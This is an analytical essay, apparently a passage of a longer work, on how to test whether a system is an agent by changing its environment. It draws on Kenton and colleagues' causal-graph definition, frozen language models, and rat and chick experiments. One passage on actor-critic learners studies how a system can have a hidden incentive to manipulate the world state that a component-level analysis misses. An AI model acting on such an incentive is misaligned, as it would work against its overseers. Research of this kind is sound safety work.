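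Ånestrand points out that a learning process may settle on a policy that isn't good for anything, and that some processes would settle on the same policy in every environment. Processes of the second kind can't be adapting to a goal. The obvious test is to run the training several times, with the reward in a different place each time, and compare the finished policies. This repeats the mouse experiment, with a whole training run in place of the mouse's few rounds of learning.

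### Fixed weights and fixed behaviour

One reader of the paper, who liked the definition but saw many obstacles to using it on real systems, described three cases that suggest a system with frozen weights might still be an agent.

The simplest case is a network trained in the mouse's three-square world with the cheese always on the left. It learned to always go left, and it still does if the cheese moves to the right. The reader agreed with Kenton and colleagues that this network is not an agent.

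In another case, the network can see the cheese. It also trained only with cheese on the left, but it learned to go towards the cheese. If the cheese moves, the network follows it, and the reader was inclined to call this network an agent.

The last case is a language model with frozen weights that controls a body in a simulated world. When someone weakens gravity, the model observes the change, reasons about it in its context (the text and observations it has taken in so far), and adjusts its movements. The reader thought this was clearly an agent.

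All three have fixed weights, and only the network that always goes left has fixed behaviour. We can write the difference down. Let f be the function that the weights determine, o what the system observes now, and c what it has kept from earlier steps:

- Always goes left: action = left
- Follows the cheese: action = f(o)
- Language model: action = f(o, c)

Freezing a language model's weights fixes the function f, but not the observation o or the context c. When c changes, the model may respond differently to the same observation. If we write its current rule as π_c(o) = f(o, c), then π_c can change while f stays the same.

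Whether the network that follows the cheese seems to adapt depends on what the tester records. Suppose the tester puts the cheese on the left in nine rounds out of ten, then switches to putting it on the right in nine out of ten. The network used to set off to the right 10% of the time and now does so 90% of the time. A tester who records only its moves will report a large change of policy, but one who also records its input will report that it still follows the same rule, "go towards the cheese", and hasn't adapted.

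But this second result isn't evidence against agency, because an ideally rational mouse that could see the cheese would keep the same rule. Going towards the cheese gets it 75% of the time wherever the cheese usually is, so the mouse has no reason to change. To tell the network from the mouse, the tester could reverse the ice, so that going towards the cheese works in only 25% of rounds and going away from it works in 75%. The mouse should learn to go away from the cheese, while the network will keep going towards it. On this evidence I would agree with Kenton and colleagues, against their reader, that the network on its own is not an agent. The same goes for AlphaGo's policy network, even though it responds to every new position on the board.

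Weaker gravity is more like reversed ice than moved cheese, since it changes what the model's actions do. The model changes its movements in response, with no retraining. Whether that counts as a change of policy depends on whether the policy is f or π_c. If it is f, the policy hasn't changed, because the weights are the same and only the input is new.

Choosing f is a problem because we could describe people in the same way. Ånestrand considers a diagram in which your policy takes your memory into account. Your policy may then hardly change from one day to the next, even as you learn a great deal, because you keep using your memory in about the same way. Yet humans are Kenton and colleagues' clearest example of agents. Learning physically alters a brain and leaves a model's weights alone, but that seems a poor reason to treat them differently. A mouse that kept notes on where it had found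 cheese, and read them before each round, would be no less of an agent than one that remembered.

So we need a rule about what belongs to the policy, and Kenton and colleagues' picture of repeated rounds suggests one. What the mouse sees during a round is an input to its policy, and what it carries over from earlier rounds is experience that can change the policy. This works well for mice. For a language model, it depends on what we call a round. If a round is a whole conversation, everything in the conversation is input and the model never adapts. If each action is a round, everything before the latest action is experience and the model adapts constantly. (The choice is part of a wider problem about dividing a system into object-level and mechanism variables.)

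Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this happens with every system. They give the example of a policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. The policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the assignment itself has to change. They cite Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. They consider the choice between such standards arbitrary.

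I think this is right about the word "adaptive" but overstates how much is left open. Whichever standard we choose, the network that follows the cheese will fail on reversed ice, and the language model will cope with weaker gravity. A tester can tell us most of what we want to know by reporting which changes the system coped with and whether anyone had to retrain it.

Another way to decide whose adaptation counts is to ask where the behaviour came from. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired state, applies corrections that a developer wrote in advance. A spacecraft may switch to a backup plan, but only because its mission plan contains that branch. Foster accepts that a large trained model is a fixed function while it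 runs, but argues that an agent built on such a model differs from these systems because it can construct and revise courses of action that nobody listed beforehand.

This separates the thermostat from the language model without mentioning weights. But a system can generate a plan without adapting. A model could write a new plan for crossing a room and stick to it after finding that the floor tilts. Conversely, a designer could program a thermostat to reverse its rule if the room cools while the heater is on. That thermostat would pass the rewiring test by itself, though it only executes a policy. It would probably fail any test its designer hadn't thought of, such as a heater that works only on alternate days.

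### How long adaptation takes

Everitt's distinction between inherited and proper agency gives each system one of two labels. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up that Everitt co-wrote, is more gradual. In it, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow four kinds of agent from Dennett. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by making changes on different timescales. For example, a tester could reverse the ice for an hour, a month or a thousand generations, and note how long the reversal has to last before behaviour changes.

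| System | What does the adapting | How long the change has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal reflex | Evolution | Many generations |
| Ordinary thermostat | Its designers | Until they design a new model |
| Network that always goes left | The training process | Until someone retrains it |
| Thermostat that learns about its house | The thermostat | Perhaps weeks |
| Mouse | The mouse | Some rounds |
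| Language model in weaker gravity | The model, using its context | Part of one task |

The table shows that answers to "is it an agent?" differ so much because they depend on how long we allow for adaptation. The reflex qualifies if we allow a thousand generations, but even the mouse may not qualify if we allow only an hour. The table also shows that a system can adapt quickly without doing the adapting itself. A company might retrain its network every night, so that it adapts faster than the thermostat that takes weeks to learn about its house, but the network would still depend on its training process to do the adapting.

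Ånestrand argues that something is less agentic if its behaviour changes too much from one step to the next. For example, a person who keeps changing their mind isn't pursuing any one goal over time, and Ånestrand suggests treating them as part of other agents' environment. An agent should adapt until its behaviour settles, and start again when the environment changes. In a system with two learners, one may settle while the other never does, so the same starting state could lead to one agent or two.

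Ånestrand's formal models require the policy to stop changing completely. This condition is hard for a language model to meet because its context grows with every step. According to the thesis, the models may still be informative when behaviour changes only slowly.

MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the top of Dennett's scale, as probable Gregorian agents, because a user can teach a model things in the prompt and because the model learned a great deal from humans during pre-training, the early stage of training on large amounts of text. Under Everitt's distinction, only the first reason concerns the model's own adaptation, since learning from a prompt happens while the model is running. Pre-training is part of the process that created the model. A model that had learned everything there and could learn nothing from its prompt would be in the same position as the thermostat.

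## Choosing the variables that describe the system

Before the first experiment, a tester has to decide, among other things, whether to include a thermostat's makers and which variables to record. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the choice of variables. If the graph leaves out the real utility, Algorithm 2 gives the utility label to the variables that directly influence it. If the graph leaves out the real decision, the algorithm gives the decision label to whatever the decision directly influences.

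The mouse example shows both effects. If a tester records the mouse's direction and the square it reaches, but not whether it gets the cheese, the mouse still changes direction when the tester reverses the ice. Because the graph now ends with the square, the tester will conclude that the mouse cares about squares for their own sake. Suppose another tester records the square and the cheese but not the direction. The mouse ends up on the right in 75% of rounds before the cheese moves and in 25% afterwards, so this tester will label the square as the mouse's decision, even though slipping also affects where the mouse ends up.

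### A thermometer and its blueprint

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. Kenton and colleagues imagine three people modelling this system, each including different variables.

The first modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by a different convention or people measured temperature on a different scale. The blueprint is therefore a decision variable, and the correctness of the readings is the utility variable.

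The second modeller leaves out the blueprint. A new temperature scale would still lead to a different thermometer, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of correctness to the mechanism of the thermometer, and the thermometer becomes the decision. The two graphs are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each. In the first graph, it is how the builders turn a blueprint into an instrument, which doesn't depend on the scale, while in the second it is which kind of thermometer they build.

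The third modeller leaves out correctness and finds that the designer adjusts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable, and in each, someone made a choice for a purpose. But I think the third is more likely to mislead. Anyone who believed the designer valued this kind of thermometer for its own sake would be surprised when the designer switched to another kind because customers used Fahrenheit.

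### Two agents or one

The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In the reinforcement learning design with an actor and a critic, the algorithm found two agents, because the actor follows the critic's forecasts of reward while the critic is trained to make those forecasts accurate. Suppose the tester changes what the actions do to the world. The actor's choices then change if the critic is free to update its forecasts, but not if the tester holds the forecasts fixed.

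If the graph includes only the action, the resulting state of the world and the reward, the influence that used to pass through the critic becomes a direct arrow to the actor's policy. The tester then finds a single agent whose utility is the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this graph as accurate too, though less detailed.

This matters for safety analysis because neither agent in the detailed graph has the reward as its utility. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that applying the standard single-agent method to that graph suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world. Yet the system as a whole does seem to have one. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related worry with a drawing in which only the critic is an agent. That drawing also implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward.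 Kenton and colleagues can reject the drawing because it doesn't label the actor's choice as a decision, as their algorithms do.

They gave no argument for why the one-agent graph should be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one in 2026, using a condition for when a coarse model faithfully summarises a detailed one:

P_detailed(τ(V) | y) = P_coarse(V* | ω(y))

V and V* are the variables of the detailed and coarse models. The function τ translates values from the first model into the second, and ω does the same for changes to the mechanisms. We should get the same probabilities whether we make a change y in the detailed model and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the change first and then make it in the coarse model. A proof shows that the one-agent graph meets this condition and that its agent chooses the best available policy for getting reward.

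It is less clear how much of this holds in general. In the discussion of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton expected that merging variables could change how many agents a tester finds and which variables get the labels, but not whether the tester finds any. Kenton had no results on this, and the paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether a tester finds any agents. The warning seems right to me. If we record only whether the mouse left the middle square and whether it reached an end square, both answers are always yes, and the tester will never find an agent.

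It would be more worrying if a coarse description could create an agent out of nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result against this. They show that a coarse variable can't be a non-trivial agent if the detailed mechanisms behind it don't respond to anything. The result assumes that the translation is valid, that every change in the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that no detail about the variable's direct causes is lost. They would like a more complete theory of when agency does and doesn't emerge.

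### The same mouse without mechanisms

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a sharper objection. Two of its authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*. In its example, a mouse can see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and moves either towards it or away from it. An ordinary causal graph of this has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese. A second graph adds a mechanism variable for each of these. According to the paper, the two graphs are essentially the same causal model, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the second. The paper also objects that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism, and it bases its own measure of goal-directedness on ordinary causal graphs instead.

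They are right about the missing definition, but I think the two drawings differ more than they suggest. The first is an ordinary causal graph, in which setting one variable leaves the rules for all the others unchanged. So it doesn't show whether the mouse would change its rule if moving towards the cheese stopped working, which the second drawing shows with an arrow. Given the first drawing, Algorithm 1 would also stop with an error rather than report that there is no agent, because it requires a mechanism for every object-level variable.

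However, we can restate the objection to avoid this reply. If we keep all six variables and seven arrows in the original mouse's graph and erase only the labels "object-level" and "mechanism", we lose no causal information, but the procedure can't start because it needs those labels as input.

In this small case we can work out which variables are mechanisms. Half of the six variables must be mechanisms, every object-level variable must have exactly one mechanism pointing to it, and no arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism. Nothing points to the ice's slipperiness or to the rule for where the cheese lies, so both must be mechanisms. The third must be the policy, because if it were the mouse's direction, its square or whether it gets the cheese, an object-level variable would point to it. But some graphs allow more than one such division, and the method doesn't help someone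 who hasn't thought to record how often the cheese is on the right as a separate variable.

### Physical systems have no labels

Ryan Carey objected to the post by Kenton and colleagues that someone must first decide what counts as a policy and which of the policy's causes count as representations of the system's influence on the world. Cheese that the mouse hasn't reached yet can't affect which way it goes. Only something that already exists can do that, such as a memory of what happened when the mouse previously went right. Carey asked how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle would have to be to count as such a representation.

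The definition partly avoids this second problem because it depends only on whether the policy responds to a change, not on what carries the information. If a mouse has a poor memory, the tester will see it respond late or not at all, but the tester still has to know what the policy is.

One reader of the paper imagined a video game world described by much less convenient variables, where each variable is a location with some property, such as its colour. No location is an agent, because agents move from one location to another. The reader guessed that the procedure would label everything as an agent.

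Suppose we describe the mouse-and-cheese system by recording, for each square, whether the mouse is on it. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse is on the left-hand square more often and the right-hand square less often. This shift stops if being on a square no longer affects who gets cheese. The squares will therefore tend to be labelled as decisions, while the mouse appears nowhere in the graph, which makes the graph of little use for finding the mouse. Probably not every square would get the label, because a square that the mouse never visits wouldn't respond.

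Kenton and colleagues advise that variables should be logically independent, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. This would exclude the description above, because a mouse on the left-hand square can't also be on the right-hand one. They also advise that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable and its mechanism, and that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. This advice rules out some bad choices but doesn't show how to find good ones. Even specialists can choose badly. Kenton and colleagues mention that an earlier paper, which Everitt co-wrote, caused some confusion by drawing a policy as if it were an object-level variable.

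The reader also asked how to find more abstract variables, such as "the mouse", so that changing them corresponds to something we could actually do to the squares. Jørgensen and colleagues require this correspondence for what they call a strong abstraction, in which each possible change in the coarse model is brought about by some change in the detailed one. This gives us a way to check a proposed set of variables, but we still have to come up with the set ourselves.

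### Letting repetition draw the line

Everitt replied to Carey that a repeated game gives a natural way to divide the variables, and he regretted not drawing more attention to the appendix where Kenton and colleagues show this with the slot-machine example. They draw two rounds side by side and add each round's policy and odds, with arrows from the first pick and payout to the second round's policy. When they leave out the first pick and payout and merge the rounds, they get a single arrow from the odds to the policy. Observing the merged policy means observing the second round's policy, while changing a merged variable means changing it in both rounds. Nothing follows the payout in the merged graph, and the arrow from the odds to the policy is terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the pick as a decision and the payout as a utility.

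Suppose the algorithm starts with machine A, stays with it after a payout and otherwise switches to machine B. If A pays out 80% of the time, the algorithm has an 80% chance of picking A in the second round. If the tester lowers A's payout probability to 30%, that chance also falls to 30%. The new arrow shows this dependence without a variable for the first payout.

The modeller adds the mechanisms by hand, so the derivation doesn't quite show Everitt's claim that this division follows from knowing only the object-level variables. But the idea behind the claim seems sound when the same situation keeps recurring. Picks and payouts vary from round to round, while the policy and the odds determine how often each pick and payout occurs, and we can estimate those frequencies by counting. The same method would identify the mechanism variables for MacDermott and colleagues' mouse.

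However, it requires the system to have rounds, and someone has to know where each one starts and ends, which was already a problem for the language model. The odds also have to stay the same from one round to the next, or the merged variable has no single value. Finally, the algorithm may learn only between rounds, so the model doesn't allow a person to change policy by abandoning a plan halfway through a round.

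Algorithm 1 also requires leaving out the first pick and payout. If they stay in the graph, arrows run from object-level variables to a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 would stop with an error because it doesn't permit such arrows. So it finds an agent only after the tester has removed the variables through which the algorithm being tested learned. We can use repetition to identify the mechanisms, but only once we have decided which variables to leave out. Everitt co-wrote the objection about mechanisms two years after giving this reply, and presumably didn't think the reply had settled the matter.

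### Is the verdict arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices about how to look at a system. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts in pursuit of it, and argue that applying each of these conditions requires such a choice.

They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. We could also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. Their argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' acknowledgement that finding an agent depends on the variables in the model. They raise the problem that any behaviour serves some goal, so that even a rock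 could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They base their case about adaptation partly on Zadeh's remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. They conclude that agency depends on the frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They leave a formal definition of frames, a proof of the claim and a rule for choosing between frames to later work.

Kenton and colleagues had largely accepted that agency is relative to the choice of variables. Their 2022 abstract proposed an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. In the later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Everitt and the other researchers propose to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It notes that interpretations of a system from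 the outside may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and it calls for modelling how the system itself initiates an action. That might remove some of the observer's influence, but someone would still have to decide where the system ends.

A property can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once we choose the seat or the track as the reference, the passenger's speed has one correct value, which we can measure, and a simple formula converts one speed into the other.

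Agency passes the first part of this comparison fairly well. Zadeh was right that we have to state what a system is adaptive to, but choosing the variables doesn't let us choose the result. Suppose we try to make the rock in the pipe count as an agent. Many rocks wash down a stream, and we record the size of whichever one is stuck in the pipe. If we widen the pipe, the small rocks will pass through and a bigger one will get stuck, so this variable does adapt to the width of the pipe. But if we add a bypass, so that the rock no longer affects how much water gets through, a wider pipe will still catch a bigger rock. The response doesn't depend on what the rock does to the water, so it fails the second condition for a terminal arrow.

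Converting between choices of variables is harder. For the actor and critic we have a proven translation, and both graphs predict that the system will change its actions if their effects on the world change. The graphs differ in the number of agents they show, much as a speed differs when measured relative to the seat or the track. But we can't assume that such a translation always exists. In the voting simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into new preferences for five imaginary national agents. They then compared the pollution levels those agents would choose with the levels that the citizens' votes produced.

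When each country used the median vote, the average error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that always predicted the levels from before the change. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the error was 0.062, against 1.254 for the baseline. When a random citizen decided for the whole country, the error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. The network may have missed a translation that exists, but on this evidence, whether we can usefully describe a country as an agent depends on how its citizens vote, not on whether a modeller prefers to talk about countries.

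The comparison with speed fails when a description leaves out too much. We can convert a speed from any frame to any other and back. But if we have recorded only that the mouse left the middle square, we can't work out which way it went. A tester who uses this description and finds no agent has less information, not an equally good point of view. So I think "arbitrary" is the wrong word for the choice of variables. We can compare two descriptions by how well they predict what happens when we change something, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might serve as a principle for choosing frames.

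MacDermott and colleagues admit that their own measure depends heavily on the choice of variables too. They recommend treating a score as evidence based on a particular set of variables, since a system may be pursuing something that nobody measured. The same applies to the adaptation test. If a tester records only the mouse's direction and the room's temperature, the mouse's behaviour will seem to change for no reason when the cheese is moved, which is a good sign that the graph needs another variable.

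## Choosing what to change: the reward's place or the effect of actions

After settling on the variables, a tester has to choose which to change. The main candidates are the place of the reward and the effect of the system's actions. In the original example, either change works because the mouse can't see the cheese and has to learn from experience which way to go. But if the mouse can see the cheese before it sets off, the two changes test different things.

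Suppose three mice can see cheese on the right, and the ice is as slippery as before. All of them go right, but for different reasons. One always goes right, one walks towards any cheese it sees, and one picks the direction it expects will get it the cheese. The table shows which way each mouse goes after it has had many rounds to learn about a change. When the tester reverses the ice or introduces the coin toss, the cheese stays in view on the right.

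| Mouse | Cheese visibly moved to the left | Ice reversed | Coin toss decides who gets cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | Right | Right | Right |
| Walks towards any cheese it sees | Left | Right | Right |
| Chooses by expected result | Left | Left | No reason to prefer either side |

If the tester only moves the cheese, a mouse that walks towards it by reflex looks just like one that chooses by result. Moving visible cheese changes what the mouse sees as well as where its reward is, and the reflex needs only the sight of the cheese. The same problem arises when researchers test trained networks by moving the reward. Reversing the ice can distinguish a reflex from a choice made for its result, as with the network that follows the cheese, because it changes what a step leads to but not what the mouse sees.

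The coin toss is hard to interpret by itself, because a mouse with no reason to prefer either side may well keep going right. The tester can learn more by also moving the cheese back and forth, since only the cheese-follower will go after it every time. (Making the cheese less appetising would be a different kind of test, of what the mouse wants.)

### Rats in a shortened maze

Psychologists were changing the effects of animals' actions long before mechanised causal graphs existed. In *Orientation in the White Rat*, Carr and Watson (1908) asked how a trained rat knows when to turn in a maze. They thought it relied on the feeling of its own movements, so that running a certain distance set off the next turn, rather than on noticing the wall and the opening when it got there.

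Carr and Watson sawed their maze into three sections, so that taking out the middle one would shorten four alleys without changing the order of the turns. Seven rats, one of them blind, first ran the sawn maze at full length for a week to get used to it. When the middle section was taken out, the rats ran straight into the ends of the shortened alleys. One female hit the first wall "with all her strength" and didn't run normally again for nine feet. Her fourth trial was perfect, but on her fifth, the next day, she hit the same wall again. On average, the rats needed 16 trials to adjust completely. Rats can often learn a maze like this from scratch in that many trials.

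The rats then ran the short maze for three weeks before Carr and Watson put the middle section back. The rats now tried to turn through a solid wall where the first short alley had ended. They also ran, often at full speed, into dead ends where the other turns used to be. Most of these errors disappeared after about 12 trials.

A sighted rat that runs headlong into a wall looks a lot like the mouse that always goes right, but the rats still got through the maze. Their first run through the shortened version averaged about 23 seconds, compared with 13 for a practised run, so they evidently found their way around the unexpected corners within a single trial. The rats therefore took days to adapt if we record when they turn, but hardly needed to adapt if we record only whether they get to the food.

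One result didn't fit Carr and Watson's explanation. At one of the shortened corners, the six sighted rats turned correctly in 115 out of 120 trials, while the blind rat had as much trouble there as anywhere else. Carr and Watson considered whether the sighted rats had used their eyes, but couldn't see why they would then crash at the other corners, and left the result unexplained. Leising and Blaisdell list the experiment among several early studies that built on the idea that running a maze becomes automatic. However, Carr (1917) wrote in *Maze Studies with the White Rat* that rats neglect sight, hearing and smell when they learn an ordinary maze, even though these senses could do the job. So the crashes show that well-practised rats weren't relying on their eyes, though they might have been able to.

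### A place, a turn or a direction

By the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what an animal learns when it learns to find food. Clark Hull thought it learned to make certain responses to certain stimuli. Edward Tolman thought it learned the layout of its surroundings and used this knowledge to get what it wanted. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tried to settle the matter in 1946 with a cross-shaped maze.

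The rats started sometimes from the south arm and sometimes from the north. For one group, the food was always in the same place. If it was in the east arm, a rat had to turn right from the south and left from the north. For the other group, the food's place varied with the starting arm, so that the same turn always led to it. Whyte (2009) reports in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* that all the rats in the place group managed ten correct runs in a row, but only three of the eight rats in the turning group did so within 72 trials.

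Starting a rat from the opposite arm changes where a right turn leads but not where the food is. The rats in the place group can't have relied on a fixed turn. But in 1949, Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews pointed out that these rats might not have learned a place either, because a rat that always headed east would have found the food from both starting arms. They moved the maze around the room so that a rat could rely on only a place, only a direction or only a turn. The rats that could rely only on place made the most errors.

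Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, found something similar with swimming rats. They trained rats to find a hidden platform in a round pool of cloudy water, 1.5 metres across. For each test, they removed the platform, moved the pool 75 centimetres and watched where the rats searched. In all four tests, the last after 240 training trials, all eight rats swam first in the direction they had learned, not to the place in the room where the platform had been. When the researchers filled another pool to the top, so that its wall hardly stood out, rats showed a modest preference for the platform's original place in the room.

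The rats in the moved pool had presumably learned the wrong thing about where the platform was, so their behavior doesn't show that they didn't want to reach it. In the earlier maze experiments, the rats may not have noticed the move. Whyte describes a 2003 study by Skinner and colleagues in which most rats failed to learn a place when the maze shifted sideways between trials. When the researchers rotated the maze instead, rats learned the place as quickly as they learned a turn or a direction. Skinner and colleagues suggested that the two starting points had looked too similar when the maze shifted sideways.

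Each of these changes excludes only the simple rules that would have led the animal somewhere else. Starting the rat from the opposite arm excludes a fixed turn, and moving the maze can exclude a fixed direction. A rat that passed both tests might still be walking towards a landmark near the food, much like the mouse that walks towards cheese. Goodman raises this possibility about a 1948 experiment in which the only landmark was a reflective disc, which a rat could simply have learned to run towards.

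The amount of training also matters. Whyte describes an experiment in which Chang and Gold trained six rats to make the same turn and tested them from the opposite arm every 20 trials. In the first test, five of the six went to where the food had been. In the later tests, most repeated the turn. The same rat could therefore pass this kind of test after 20 trials and fail it after 40. Goodman quotes the psychologist Frank Restle, who concluded in 1957 that nothing in a rat's nature makes it a place learner or a response learner.

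### Chicks and a receding food cup

An experiment on chicks comes closest to reversing the ice. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put hungry chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a food cup they already knew. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks it moved half as far as the chick did, and for another 20 it moved twice as far. If a chick starts at a distance g from the cup and walks a distance d towards it, the distance left is

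g + (k − 1)d

where k is how far the cup moves for each centimetre the chick moves. When k is a half, this equals g − d/2, so the chick gets to the cup by walking twice the original distance. When k is 2, it equals g + d, and every step towards the cup leaves the chick one step further from it. The only way to reach the cup is to walk away and let it catch up. A chick that starts 7.6 centimetres from the cup has to walk 7.6 centimetres the other way.

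For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved. For the others, Hershberger moved the visible surroundings along with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food. These were the success rates:

| What moved | Half as far as the chick | Twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 99% | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The chicks whose cup moved twice as far mostly chased it away. Hershberger then switched the motor off and gave every chick ten more trials with a stationary cup. All four groups succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were still hungry, could walk well enough and knew what the cup was.

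When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks in the reversed condition at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting position. They walked to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, then turned and ate. But as they got better at this, they started turning too early. A chick that had turned towards the cup ran after it, and each chick's performance declined again. If the experiment had ended when they were at their best, it would have looked as if they had adapted.

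In the harder condition, where the surroundings moved too, one chick succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway with its head up, apparently watching for a piece of tape above the cup, and lowered its head when the tape was in front of it. When it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Hershberger concluded that a chick can choose what to approach, but can't choose whichever leg movements will get it there. Its legs automatically respond to the difference between what it sees and what it is trying to see. In this, the chick is similar to the mouse that walks towards any cheese it sees. But the chicks were under two weeks old, and Hershberger had raised them in small cages that were dark for most of the day, so the result may not apply to adult hens. Hershberger also accepted that an animal able to reorganise its own control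 system could in principle overcome the reversal.

### Is the test too strict?

It would be strange to deny that a hungry chick running after a food cup is trying to get the food. People fail at unfamiliar reversals too. To back a trailer to the left, a driver has to start by turning the steering wheel to the right. Many beginners turn it left, and then turn it even further left when the trailer goes the wrong way, but they are clearly trying to park.

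Psychologists have had a version of this argument about Hershberger's chicks. Heyes and Dickinson had proposed tests of whether an animal's behaviour is intentional. One uses an omission schedule, in which the animal loses its reward if it makes a certain response. An animal that keeps responding anyway does not seem to be doing it for the reward. Allen and Bekoff objected that the animal might still believe the response brings food, because a success rate of about 30%, as in Hershberger's experiment, could be enough to support that belief. Heyes and Dickinson rejected the objection and saw it as an example of how hard it is to refute everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires.

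The 30% figure is weaker evidence for such a belief than it seems. The cup got closer only when the chick moved away from it, so a chick that approached it got nothing except an occasional beakful. But a chick may also have assumptions that don't come from experience. *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes virtual-reality experiments in which chicks kept acting as if hidden objects continued to exist, even after seeing thousands of examples in which they didn't and none in which they did. If a chick is equally unable to give up the assumption that walking towards food brings it closer, it might choose by expected result and still fail Hershberger's test.

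A better reply to the objection that the test is too strict is that systems differ in the range of changes they can cope with. We can list many changes that alter which action is best and note which ones a system copes with. The mouse that always goes right copes with none of them. The cheese-follower copes when the cheese moves but not when the ice is reversed. People cope with many, partly because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, we can tell them what has changed. Even so, Kenton and colleagues say only that humans would "usually" adapt.

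However, coping with a change doesn't always require adaptation. The chicks whose cup moved half as far had never encountered a cup like it, but they nearly always reached it. They didn't need a new policy, because "walk towards the cup until you can eat" still worked. A tester who wants evidence of adaptation should look for changes that would make the old policy fail.

Thinking in terms of a range makes it harder to keep a yes-or-no definition of agency. The adaptation definition doesn't say which changes an agent has to handle, or how many. If one is enough, Hershberger's chicks may qualify based on their best days. If an agent has to handle every change, as the theorem's assumption of perfect rationality requires, people don't qualify. A standard between these two would need a list of required changes or a minimum score.

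Replacing the yes or no with a single score wouldn't solve this. The thermostat with a built-in reversal rule can handle a rewired heater. The chicks mostly couldn't handle a reversed runway, but a chick can handle many changes that would defeat any thermostat. Because each can handle changes the other can't, there may be no answer to which is more of an agent unless we decide how much each change matters. We can still give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system adapts to a particular change, such as reversed ice. The tester should choose the changes before seeing the results, since any failure is easy to excuse afterwards by saying the change was outside the system's range.

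### Which change to make first

Moving the reward is usually a sensible first test, provided it moves far enough or often enough that a different action becomes better. This is often the easiest change for a system to handle, so we learn more from a failure than we would in a harder test. If a mouse doesn't go after cheese it can plainly see on the left, it isn't simply walking towards cheese, and it probably isn't choosing by result. If it does follow the cheese, we can rule out a fixed habit of going right, but not a reflex to walk towards cheese.

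The next step is to change what the actions do while keeping what the system sees the same. If a mouse on reversed ice learns to set off away from the cheese, it is neither always going right nor simply walking towards cheese. Because this one result rules out both explanations, a tester who can run only one experiment, and expects the mouse to succeed, should start with this change.

If the mouse keeps walking towards the cheese on reversed ice, the result is harder to interpret. The mouse may be acting on reflex, or it may be choosing actions for their expected results but have failed to work out what the ice now does. A less unusual change may help, such as starting the animal from the opposite side of a maze, as Tolman and colleagues did. The tester should check which simple rules would still succeed after the change, because otherwise a rat that always heads east may seem to know where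 the food is.

After that, the tester can keep moving the cheese but make the mouse's position irrelevant to getting it. If the mouse stops following the cheese, we can rule out a reflex triggered by the sight of cheese alone. If it keeps following the cheese long after this has stopped helping it get any, its current rewards don't explain the behavior, though past rewards may have taught it to follow.

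When a system fails, the tester should undo the change and try the original task again, as Hershberger did by switching off the motor. If the animal immediately succeeds, we can rule out that it had lost its appetite or become too tired to walk.

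## Making sure the system can know about the change

Undoing the change doesn't show whether the animal found out about it. If the cheese is moved and the mouse still turns right, it may have a stiff leg, or it may want the cheese badly and not know that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues write that a system moved by reasons would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. They put "knew" in quotation marks, perhaps because it is hard to say what it means for a mouse to know something, and harder still for a firm.

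### What the mouse believes and where the cheese is

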